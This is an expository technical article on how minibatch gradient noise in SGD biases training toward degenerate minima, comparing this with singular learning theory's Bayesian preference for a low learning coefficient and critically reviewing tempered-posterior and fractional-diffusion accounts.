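# How gradient noise draws SGD toward degenerate and invariant parameter regions

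## Gradient noise, degenerate points and the learning coefficient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with small variations, trains nearly every neural network. A loss function measures how badly the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, fit the training data. Ordinary gradient descent computes the slope of the loss over the whole dataset and takes a small step downhill. SGD instead estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen examples, called a minibatch, so each step takes far less computation but has a small random error.

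Gradient noise affects which parameters SGD reaches instead of simply averaging out. This matters because a large network usually has a vast number of parameter settings that fit the training data equally well but can behave quite differently on new data. Theorists have described three such effects. Noise can pull SGD onto sets of parameters where some neurons are dead (they contribute nothing) or exact duplicates of one another. Once the training loss has reached zero, noise can push SGD along the zero-loss solutions toward flatter ones. And where a network has many equivalent copies of one solution, related by a symmetry, noise can leave SGD at some copies rather than others.

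Bayesian statistics has a similar preference. In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with partly redundant parameters, probability concentrates on the most degenerate solutions, roughly those whose parameters can vary the most without raising the loss. It is unsettled whether the two preferences are the same phenomenon. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian geometry also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, also call the relation between Bayesian sampling and SGD a long-standing open question, but argue for a close link.

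### One step of SGD

Take n training examples and write ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on example i at parameters w. The training loss L(w) is the mean of ℓᵢ(w) over all n examples. At each step SGD picks B examples at random, averages their gradients into an estimate ĝ, and moves a distance set by the learning rate η:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ĝₜ, with ĝₜ = ∇L(wₜ) + ξₜ.

The second equation splits the estimate into the true gradient and a noise term ξ with mean zero. The size and shape of ξ depend on how much the gradients differ from one example to the next. Write Σ(w) for the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients,

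Σ(w) = mean over i of [∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ] − ∇L ∇Lᵀ.

A minibatch of B independent draws then has gradient noise with covariance Σ(w)/B. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣ(w)v is the variance across examples of the loss's slope along v. If this variance is zero, every example has the same slope along v, so the choice of minibatch doesn't affect the gradient in that direction.

Σ depends on the losses of individual examples, not only on their average. Suppose there is a single parameter w, and half the examples have loss (w − 1)² while the other half have (w + 1)². The average loss is w² + 1, and the gradients are 2w − 2 and 2w + 2, so their variance is 4 at every w. If instead half the examples have loss ½w² and half have 3w²/2, the average is w², the same curve up to a constant. But the gradients are now w and 3w, so their variance is w², which is zero at the minimum.

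For small learning rates, theorists often replace the sequence of steps by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a differential equation with a random driving term. One step adds a random displacement with covariance η²Σ/B. Let each step take a time η. Then 1/η steps fit into one unit of time, and their covariances add up to (η/B)Σ. With T = η/B, the equation is

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(TΣ(w)) dW,

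where W is Brownian motion and the root is a matrix square root. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) has the same equation with a clock that advances by one per step, which puts an extra η in front of the gradient. The approximation fails when the learning rate is not small.

T is the noise level. In this equation, halving the batch size and doubling the learning rate have the same effect on the noise. But the noise strength at a point w is TΣ(w), and Σ varies with both position and direction. The noise would be isotropic (equally strong in all directions) and the same at all points only if Σ were the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere. The SDE would then be Langevin dynamics, the textbook model of a particle subject to thermal noise.

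### What the noise looks like at zero loss

*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-line proof that ordinary minibatch noise disappears when the training loss reaches zero. Per-example losses are never negative, so if their average is zero, each of them is zero. Each loss is then at its minimum and has zero gradient, so every minibatch gradient is also zero and SGD does not move the parameters.

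Much of the literature assumes that Σ is proportional to the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L. This assumption fails at the zero-loss points of an ordinary network, where one would most like to use it, because Σ is zero there but H is not (the loss curves upward in some directions).

There is a setting in which the proportionality holds exactly, and much of the theory of SGD at zero loss relies on it. This is label noise, a fresh random error added to the training label at every step. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, use the squared loss and shift the label yᵢ up or down by a fixed amount δ, with equal probability. Let fᵢ(w) be the network's output on example i. The gradient on the shifted label is

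(fᵢ(w) − yᵢ ∓ δ) ∇fᵢ(w).

At a point that fits all the clean labels, fᵢ = yᵢ and only ∓δ ∇fᵢ remains. Its mean is zero and its covariance is δ² times the average of ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ. The Hessian of the clean loss ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², averaged over examples, has two parts: the average of ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ, and the average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ. The second part is zero because the residuals are zero. So

Σ = δ² H at every zero-loss point.

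If v is a flat direction, meaning Hv = 0, then vᵀΣv = δ² vᵀHv = 0, so there is no gradient noise along v. The average of (∇fᵢ · v)² is also zero, so ∇fᵢ · v = 0 for every example. To first order, a step along v therefore does not change the network's outputs on the training set, and a label error can only push the parameters in directions that change an output.

At a zero-loss point, label noise therefore perturbs the parameters in the steep directions but not in the flat ones. This is exact only at the zero-loss points themselves. A small distance away, the residuals are no longer zero, so Σ may differ from δ²H and there may be noise along v.

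### Degenerate points

A critical point of the loss is a point where the gradient is zero. It is degenerate if the Hessian there has at least one zero eigenvalue, meaning that the loss has no second-order curvature in at least one direction.

Large networks are normally degenerate. Li and colleagues consider a model with D parameters and one output that fits n examples exactly. If the n output gradients are linearly independent, the zero-loss solutions form a smooth surface of dimension D − n and the Hessian has rank n. With a million parameters and ten thousand examples, every solution has 990,000 flat directions. Levine gives a more structural example. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding neuron is dead because the next layer doesn't use its output, so the matching row of the preceding matrix can change freely without altering the network's output.

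In both cases the loss is exactly constant along the flat directions, but a zero eigenvalue does not require this. The loss w⁴ increases on either side of its minimum at w = 0, yet its second derivative there is zero. Such losses arise when parameters multiply each other. For example, if a model's output is w² and the target is 0, the squared loss is ½w⁴. If a label error changes the target to ±δ, the gradient becomes 2w(w² ∓ δ), which is zero at w = 0 for any δ, so SGD started there never leaves.

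Since nearly every solution of a large network is degenerate, the yes-or-no property says little. One needs to know how degenerate.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory measures the degree of degeneracy by volume. Take a minimum w₀ and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w₀). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and for analytic losses it does so according to a fixed law:

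V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and the positive integer m is the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the loss tolerance is halved. With a lower λ, the set of good parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so the minimum is more degenerate.

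In the simplest case, the loss is w^(2k). It is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), which is an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1. This gives λ = 1/2 for w² and λ = 1/4 for w⁴. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴. At ε = 0.00000001, the lengths are 0.0002 and 0.02. The interval around the flatter minimum is 10 times as long at the first tolerance and 100 times as long at the second, and this ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

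For an ordinary quadratic bowl with d parameters, λ = d/2. If some directions are exactly flat and the rest curve quadratically, λ is half the number of curved directions, however strongly they curve. For example, the losses 100w² and w² have the same λ, because the factor of 100 only changes c. By the same reasoning, λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove. Such a change can alter the Hessian. For example, substituting w = 2u changes the second derivative of w² from 2 to 8.

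The multiplicity m can exceed 1 only when there are at least two parameters. For example, the loss a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 is zero along both axes. The area where a²b² < ε is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin. Elsewhere on the axes, the loss locally behaves like a constant times a single square, so m = 1. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, counts a point as more singular than another if its λ is lower, or if their λ is equal and its m is higher.

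Different points on the same connected set of solutions can have different learning coefficients λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, it rises like w₂⁴ near the line w₂ = 0, where λ = 1/4, and like w₁² near the line w₁ = 0, where λ = 1/2. Moving along the zero-loss solutions can therefore change λ without changing the loss. One can compute λ by hand in a small model, using tools from algebraic geometry, but has to estimate it by sampling in a real network.

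### Free energy

Bayesian learning reweights parameters instead of following a gradient. It starts with a prior probability density φ(w) over parameters and multiplies it by the probability that each w assigns to the data. When the loss L(w) is the average negative log-probability of the n examples, the posterior is proportional to φ(w) e^(−nL(w)). The posterior weight of a region is the integral of this expression over the region, and its free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

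Near a minimum w₀, a point whose loss exceeds the minimum by ε has its weight cut by a factor e^(−nε). Points count for something until ε reaches about 1/n. So the weight of the neighbourhood is roughly e^(−nL(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), and taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proved the formula for a whole model, and Lau and colleagues carry it over to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. It has conditions. The prior must be positive at w₀, w₀ must be at least as degenerate as the other minimisers nearby, and the log-likelihood ratios must satisfy a bound on their variance. The bound holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. For real data, Lau and colleagues concede, it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is. Strictly, λ and m in the formula belong to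 the population loss, the expected loss on fresh data, while L(w₀) is the loss on the training set.

When two minima have equal loss, the nL terms cancel, leaving the difference in λ times log n, apart from multiplicity and constants. *Patterning* (2026) states this as the rule of internal model selection: among solutions of equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. The odds in favour of the more degenerate minimum are about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the gap in λ. For the losses w⁴ and w² the gap is 1/4, so the odds are about 10 to 1 at ten thousand examples and 100 to 1 at a hundred million. Two regions of a network could differ in λ by much more than 1/4, which would make the odds far larger.

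With enough data, the posterior always favors a minimum with lower loss over a more degenerate one. Suppose the w² minimum has a loss lower by 0.001. At n = 1,000 it gains 1 from its better fit and loses about 1.7 through its higher λ, so the posterior still favors the degenerate minimum. At n = 10,000 the gain is 10 and the penalty about 2.3, so the posterior favors the w² minimum. With enough data, then, λ only decides between minima with equal loss, but that choice matters because λ also controls generalization. For a Bayesian learner whose model contains the truth, Watanabe's theory gives an expected error on new data of λ/n to leading order.

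### Symbols

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η | learning rate |
| B | batch size |
| n | number of training examples |
| T | noise level, η/B |
| Σ | covariance of the gradient across examples (divide by B for minibatch noise) |
| H | Hessian of the loss |
| λ | learning coefficient |
| m | multiplicity |

Papers in this area use conflicting notation, which can cause misreadings. Ziyin and colleagues write λ for the learning rate, as does *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, but in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Ziyin and colleagues also write Σ for the scatter of the parameters around a minimum and C for the gradient noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write m for the number of examples. All results below use the notation in the table.

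### Same points, same proportions, same reason?

SGD and the Bayesian posterior could agree in a weak sense or in a strong one, and it helps to keep these apart.

Even the weakest claim, that SGD and the Bayesian posterior end up at the same points, is not obvious. Larsson writes that there is little a priori reason to expect methods like SGD to be biased toward singular solutions, but points to growing empirical evidence that they are. He also notes that singular learning theory concerns the singularities of the population loss as the number of samples n grows, whereas theories of SGD usually concern the training loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks.

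Even if SGD and the posterior favour the same points, they need not favour them in the same proportions. The Bayesian odds between two minima of equal loss grow like n^Δλ, which does not depend on η or B. Suppose we copy every example in the training set once, so that the dataset has 2n entries. The loss surface L, Σ and the distribution of a minibatch drawn with replacement are all unchanged, so SGD with the same η and B behaves exactly as before. But the posterior computed as if the 2n entries were independent is sharper, and its odds in favour of the w⁴ minimum over the w² minimum rise by about 19%, a factor of 2^(1/4). Conversely, changing η/B changes the noise in SGD but not the posterior. Any exact correspondence in proportions would need a rule that converts η/B, on a fixed dataset, into an effective number of examples.

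The posterior weights a degenerate minimum heavily because there is a lot of volume around it, whereas SGD might linger there because the noise is weak. The two one-parameter datasets from earlier show that these mechanisms are distinct. Their average losses are w² + 1 and w², so with the same prior and the same number of examples they have identical posteriors, and λ = 1/2 in both. Yet SGD on the first dataset keeps jittering around zero for as long as it runs, while on the second, with a small learning rate, it converges to zero. The difference lies entirely in Σ, which the posterior does not contain. An argument that uses λ to derive which minima SGD favors therefore has to assume something about the noise as well.

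## The view that SGD samples a tempered Bayesian posterior

The simplest assumption is that the gradient noise is isotropic and the same everywhere, so that Σ(w) = σ²I with σ² constant. Under this assumption, λ does predict which minima SGD favours, and a one-line formula converts η/B into an effective number of examples. People who regard SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler think that late training is close enough to this case for the comparison to be useful, or that a more elaborate version of the argument covers real networks.

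### Temperature under isotropic noise

With isotropic noise the SDE becomes dw = −∇L dt + √(Tσ²) dW. Instead of following one run, consider the probability density p(w, t) of a great many runs. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which combines the probability that the gradient carries downhill with the probability that the noise spreads out:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇L + ½Tσ²∇p).

At equilibrium no probability flows anywhere, so the bracket is zero at every point. Dividing by p gives ∇log p = −(2/(Tσ²))∇L, and integrating gives the stationary density

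p(w) ∝ exp(−2L(w)/(Tσ²)).

In physics, a system with energy L at temperature τ has density proportional to exp(−L/τ), the Boltzmann distribution. SGD has the same density with τ = Tσ²/2. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the temperature, so runs spend more time at higher loss.

The Bayesian posterior with a flat prior is proportional to exp(−nL), so the two densities differ only in the number multiplying L. SGD behaves like a posterior computed from

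n* = 2/(Tσ²) = 2B/(ησ²)

examples instead of n. Statisticians call such a distribution, in which a constant rescales the log-likelihood, a tempered posterior.

The free-energy formula then carries over with n* in place of n. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and σ² = 0.2, n* is 10,000. In the earlier example, the w² minimum, whose loss is 0.001 below that of the w⁴ minimum, has the lower free energy at 10,000 examples but not at 1,000. Raising the learning rate tenfold would reduce n* to 1,000, so SGD would favor the more degenerate w⁴ minimum instead. The most attractive consequence of this view is that η/B controls the trade-off between loss and degeneracy.

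Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, link SGD's noise scale to a temperature in the same way, under the same condition on the noise. They also show that a posterior sample comes from a given minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, e^(−F), where F is the minimum's free energy.

The stationary density must also have a finite integral, and training runs must last long enough to reach equilibrium, which includes crossing any barriers between minima. The integral diverges if an exactly flat direction extends to infinity, although weight decay can fix this.

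The temperature is also far from the Bayesian one at ordinary settings. For n* to equal n, the learning rate must be 2B/(nσ²). If the gradient noise of a network with a million parameters has a total variance of about 1, σ² is about one millionth. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, the required learning rate is then 20,000, which is far too large to train any network. At a learning rate of 0.1, n* is two billion. If the isotropic model held, SGD would be an extremely cold sampler, giving loss differences 200,000 times the weight that the posterior gives them.

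### Sampling in a quadratic bowl

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, dropped the assumption that gradient noise is isotropic but kept the assumption that SGD reaches equilibrium. They wanted a sampler that needs little compute, so they ran SGD at a constant learning rate and treated its iterates around the minimum as draws from the posterior. They assumed that the minibatch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance barely changes near the minimum, that the SDE approximates the discrete steps well, and that SGD stays in a region where the loss is quadratic with a positive definite Hessian, meaning that it curves upward in every direction.

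The iterates then settle into a Gaussian cloud whose covariance S solves

SH + HS = TΣ.

The posterior in the same bowl has covariance H⁻¹/n. If Σ = σ²I, SGD's stationary covariance is S = ½Tσ²H⁻¹, which agrees with the Boltzmann formula. But label noise at zero-loss points produces Σ = cH, which gives S = ½Tc·I, so SGD has the same variance in every direction. If one direction curves 100 times as strongly as another, the posterior's variance is 100 times smaller along it, so no learning rate makes the two covariances match.

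The single learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions coincide) between SGD's stationary distribution and the posterior is η = 2BD/(n tr Σ), where D is the number of parameters. For isotropic noise this reduces to the 2B/(nσ²) above. Mandt and colleagues get an exact match only by multiplying each minibatch gradient by the matrix (2B/n)Σ⁻¹, which slows SGD down in the noisy directions. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, their predicted scatter was close to the measured scatter.

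Preconditioning with Σ⁻¹ and approximating the loss as quadratic both fail for large networks. Σ is an average over n examples, so its rank is at most n and it has no inverse when there are more parameters than examples. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little isotropic noise to get around this. The quadratic approximation is a bigger problem for studying degeneracy. Every minimum with a positive definite Hessian has λ = D/2, so a theory restricted to such minima cannot reveal a preference for low λ.

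### Comparing functions instead of parameters

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted which functions training produces instead of analysing the geometry of the minima. Their main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 10,000 images to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They defined a function as a network's answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ functions, about 10³⁰. They trained a million networks from random starting points until each made no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, the limit of a Bayesian network as its layers become infinitely wide.

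SGD's probabilities agreed closely with the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both SGD and the Gaussian process found held 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The two probabilities of a frequent function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function had a posterior probability of 10⁻³⁰. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Strong correlations also appeared with convolutional and recurrent networks, and with variants of SGD such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step.

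The match weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so most training runs reached functions that the Gaussian process did not find.

Some of the finer differences follow η/B. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 brought it back to 2.14%. With squared error, however, larger batches gave better results, so η/B does not explain all of the differences.

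These experiments are good evidence that trained networks and Bayesian networks give similar answers, but much weaker evidence that SGD samples from an equilibrium. Training stopped after the first error-free pass through the data, long before any equilibrium could form. Mingard and colleagues prefer the explanation that functions occupying a huge volume of parameter space also tend to attract a huge volume of starting points, so almost any search reaches them first. They add that gradient descent without minibatch noise generalises about as well as SGD, which suggests that the noise is not the main reason SGD generalises. The experiments also compare only functions, so they don't show which of the many parameter settings behind one function SGD prefers, and λ is a property of the parameter setting.

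### Diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker presented the most ambitious version of this view at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They want an equilibrium argument that holds even when minima are degenerate, and they start from how far the weights move. Under ordinary diffusion, the distance R(t) from the starting point grows like t^(1/2). In neural networks, the distance usually grows faster than that early in training and more slowly later. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the late slowdown to the shape of the low-loss region, which they treat like a porous material such as soil. The pores are the sets of low-loss parameters, and dead ends and bottlenecks delay a particle wandering through them.

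To describe the slow spreading, they replace the time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional one:

𝒟ₜ^α p = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L), with 0 < α < 1.

D is a diffusion coefficient and γ sets the strength of the gradient. The Caputo derivative 𝒟ₜ^α averages the past rates of change of p, weighting the rate from a time s ago in proportion to s^(−α). The evolution of p therefore depends on its whole history, which matches the average behavior of a particle that keeps getting stuck. The published equation has a minus sign on the gradient term, but that would make high-loss points the most probable, and the steady state that Hennick and De Baerdemacker then give requires the plus sign.

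How quickly a particle moves through the material depends on two dimensions. The fractal dimension d_f describes the volume of pore space within a distance R, which scales as R^(d_f). The spectral dimension d_s describes the volume a diffusing particle visits in time t, which scales as t^(d_s/2). If the particle fills the space it has reached, these volumes are equal, so R grows like t^(d_s/(2d_f)). Physicists write this as R ∼ t^(1/d_walk), where d_walk = 2d_f/d_s is the walk dimension. The walk dimension is 2 for ordinary diffusion and larger when the medium slows the particle down.

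The link to singular learning theory comes at this point. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the local learning coefficient as the fractal dimension, since both are exponents in a volume law, and so obtain

d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

Crossing a distance ξ takes a time of about ξ^(d_walk), and a diffusion coefficient has units of distance squared over time. The effective coefficient at the length scale ξ is therefore

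D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

The scale ξ sets how coarsely one averages over the fine structure. It must be large enough to smooth out small fluctuations but small enough to keep the large features.

The last step resembles the isotropic case. In a steady state the fractional derivative is zero, so the memory drops out. If D_ξ is roughly constant over a region, the density there is

p_s(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D_ξ).

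With γ = 1, raising p_s to the power nD_ξ gives e^(−nL), the likelihood of the data. Multiplying this by the prior and normalising gives the posterior. In the region, SGD's density is therefore a tempered likelihood with an effective number of examples 1/D_ξ. In the isotropic model D was ½Tσ², but here it depends on the geometry of the loss surface, through λ, and on how easily SGD can move, through d_s. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering to mean that SGD puts more weight on some areas than the posterior does because it cannot reasonably reach the others.

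They also derive a reason for SGD to stay longer near degenerate points. If the noise along the degenerate directions is isotropic, the time SGD takes to leave a region is proportional to the region's low-loss volume and inversely proportional to both the diffusion coefficient and a measure of the size of the exits. The volume is about ε^λ for a loss tolerance ε, so a lower λ means more volume and a longer stay.

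### Displacement fits and the two-moons test

In their first set of experiments, Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested whether displacement follows a power law late in training. They took three small language models already trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and trained them for another 1,000 steps. They also fitted a new output layer to image classifiers with Adam, then switched to SGD for 2,000 steps at a very low learning rate. They estimated λ by sampling.

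| Model | λ | d_s | r² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.98 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.98 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | ≈ 1 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | ≈ 1 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | ≈ 1 |

The fits are excellent, but they provide little evidence about λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtain d_s from the same fit, by setting the slope of log R against log t equal to d_s/(2λ) and solving, so any value of λ would reproduce the slope with a suitable d_s. The r² values therefore support a power law but don't test the formula 2λ/d_s. For the same reason, their predicted inequality d_s ≤ λ only means that the slope is at most ½. In the image classifiers the slope is tiny. For ResNet18 it is about 0.004, so the displacement grows by about 3% over the 2,000 steps, and almost any smooth curve would fit.

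An independent measurement of d_s would help, because the fitted value is unstable. When one network was trained on handwritten digits from 50 different starting points, λ stayed between 18.4 and 23.8, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. A negative dimension has no meaning in the theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute such values to the early, fast phase of training, which they left in the data.

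The second experiment examines the steady state directly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to separate the two interleaved crescents of the "moons" dataset, which had 512 points. They trained it from 500 random starting points, discarded the runs that didn't converge, and estimated λ for the rest. The solutions were concentrated at the lower values of λ. To approximate the Bayesian posterior, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds isotropic noise to SGD so that it samples from the posterior when the steps are small. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of probability in each.

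Before tempering, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. Tempering the posterior with ξ = 0.5 made its cluster shares almost match SGD's, with a KL divergence of 0.009. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but ξ was a free parameter. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried a range of values and looked at the KL divergence between the observed and predicted SGD distributions, so the agreement is partly a fit. A stronger test would choose ξ on one dataset or architecture and use it unchanged on another.

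The Bayesian side of the comparison also depends on SGD. The SGLD runs began at the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, so they are poorly suited to finding posterior probability in regions that SGD never reached. Mandt and colleagues had shown that SGLD with a fixed step size overestimates the posterior's spread, though the error may be small at the learning rate of 0.00001 used here.

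Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that D_ξ is higher where λ is low, but for a fixed d_s that is true only when ξ is greater than 1. The value that fits the experiment, ξ = 0.5, reverses this relation between degeneracy and speed. At that value, a region with d_walk = 3 has D_ξ = 2 and one with d_walk = 4 has D_ξ = 4, so the region with the lower λ has the smaller coefficient.

### Where the derivation is exposed

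Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that a steady state exists and that batches are large enough to keep the noise from dominating the dynamics. Their conference abstract limits the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "(if it exists)". They show that the distribution never settles if a small steady drift, proportional to t, accompanies the slow diffusion, because the drift eventually dominates. They also concede that label noise could keep probability circulating indefinitely.

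The scalar diffusion coefficient is harder to defend. Noise in a network is far stronger in some directions than in others, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from a diffusion matrix equal to (η/B)H. They prove that this matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as η/B shrinks, but this happens only because every entry shrinks to zero. Noise that is 1,000 times stronger along one direction than along another stays 1,000 times stronger at any η/B. A single temperature requires these ratios to be close to 1, and it cannot describe noise that vanishes in some parameter regions but not in others.

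The formula for the walk dimension also fails in a simple case. With three parameters, the loss ½x², and isotropic noise, the particle stays near x = 0 and diffuses freely in the two flat directions, so d_walk = 2 and d_s = 2. But λ = ½, so the formula gives 2λ/d_s = ½ instead of 2, and the inequality d_s ≤ λ fails too. This happens because λ measures how volume grows with the loss tolerance, whereas a fractal dimension measures how volume grows with distance. These can differ, so treating λ as a fractal dimension is an analogy that needs experimental support.

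Finally, the steady-state formula applies only within a region where D_ξ, and therefore λ, is roughly constant. But whether SGD favors degenerate regions depends on how it divides its time between regions with different λ. The formula therefore doesn't justify comparing clusters in the moons experiment, however closely the numbers agree.

### What singular learning theory leaves open

Watanabe's theorems concern the posterior and don't involve an optimiser. Larsson, who works within singular learning theory, points out that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible in practice, so practitioners run SGD on a fixed sample instead. Whether gradient noise moves SGD along a singular set of solutions toward its most singular points is a separate question about dynamics. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a study of toy loss surfaces, says that we still lack a theory of deep learning inspired by singular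 learning theory.

Even a perfect Bayesian sampler might not follow λ in practice. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's limit as a theorem but questions how far it applies. The formula for the free energy holds as n grows with the network fixed, and the number of examples it requires could, at worst, be exponential in the number of parameters. The formula also needs exact degeneracy. For example, when a large matrix is approximated by a product of two narrower ones, the theory gives an interesting answer if some singular values of the matrix (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero. In trained networks they tend to fall off gradually, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy with n. So if SGD did sample a tempered posterior, one would still have to check that the posterior at n* examples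 ranks minima by λ.

It is easy to see why SGD would end up in broad basins, but singular learning theory also posits a preference for the special points where several such basins intersect. The sceptical *my impression of singular learning theory* identifies nothing in SGD that would draw it to those points.

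## Isotropic noise drifts toward minima with a lower learning coefficient

For isotropic noise, the missing pull toward the points where basins intersect may be a drift toward lower λ. Larsson argues that when the noise is weak, a run moving along a connected set of minima should pass from parts with higher λ to parts with lower λ, without having to cross a barrier or reach overall equilibrium. The source of the pull is easiest to see in a simpler case, a smooth valley where λ is the same everywhere.

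### Drift along a smooth valley

Take two parameters x and y and the loss

L = ½h(x)y²,

where h is positive. Every point with y = 0 has zero loss, so the x-axis is a valley of minima. The number h(x) measures how steeply the walls rise at x, and it is the only nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian there. With isotropic noise of strength s² = Tσ², the SDE is

dx = −½h′(x)y² dt + s dW₁,

dy = −h(x)y dt + s dW₂.

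The loss pulls y back toward zero while the noise pushes it away, so y quickly settles into a Gaussian spread with variance s²/(2h). The position x changes much more slowly. On the valley floor there is no force on x at all, but the noise keeps the run slightly off the floor, and at a fixed height y the loss is lower where the walls are less steep. Replacing y² by its average s²/(2h) gives the drift of x:

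−½h′ · s²/(2h) = −(s²/4)(log h)′.

So the run drifts toward the wider part of the valley, with random motion of strength s² on top.

Li and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the Hessian has the same rank M at every point of it, and that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) from nearby points ends on the surface. To separate the slow motion from the fast, they follow the point where gradient flow from the current parameters would end. The gradient can't move this point, so only the noise does. As η shrinks, the position after about 1/η² steps converges in distribution to Brownian motion on the surface plus the drift

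−¼ ∇ log|H|₊,

where |H|₊ is the product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, the gradient runs along the surface, and the units make the noise variance 1. Their corollary for isotropic noise has ½ in place of ¼, but their general theorem gives ¼, which also agrees with the calculation above.

Movement along the valley is slow but feasible. Li and colleagues estimate that reaching the valley takes about 1/η steps and travelling along it takes about 1/η², whereas jumping to a separate basin should take at least about e^(1/η). At a learning rate of η = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 100, 10,000 and about 10⁴³ steps. A preference that acts along a connected valley therefore matters far more to training than one that acts only between separate minima.

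### The next term of the free energy

At equilibrium, the slow motion in the example has density proportional to h^(−1/2) because the run spends time at each position in proportion to the volume of low-loss points there. At position x, the loss is below ε where |y| < √(2ε/h), so the valley's width at a given loss is also proportional to h^(−1/2). Where h is four times as large, the valley is half as wide and the run spends half as much time per unit of length.

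Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, consider a compact, connected surface of minima whose Hessian is nondegenerate in the directions normal to it. They prove that as the temperature falls to zero, the Boltzmann distribution converges to a density proportional to |H|₊^(−1/2) on the surface. This density is positive everywhere, so the distribution does not concentrate at the flattest point. In the limit, a point where |H|₊ is four times as large as at the flattest point still has half the density.

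The free energy contains the same quantity. On a surface where M directions curve and the rest are flat, λ = M/2 and m = 1 at every point, so λ log n can't distinguish one part of the valley from another. For a small patch of fixed size, with a flat prior, the next term is

F ≈ nL + (M/2) log n + ½ log|H|₊ + constant.

Isotropic noise therefore makes the parameters drift toward lower values of the first free energy term that varies along the valley. Unlike λ log n, this term doesn't grow with n, but it can still be large. If each of 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues is 10% smaller in one patch than in another, the free energies of the two patches differ by about 527.

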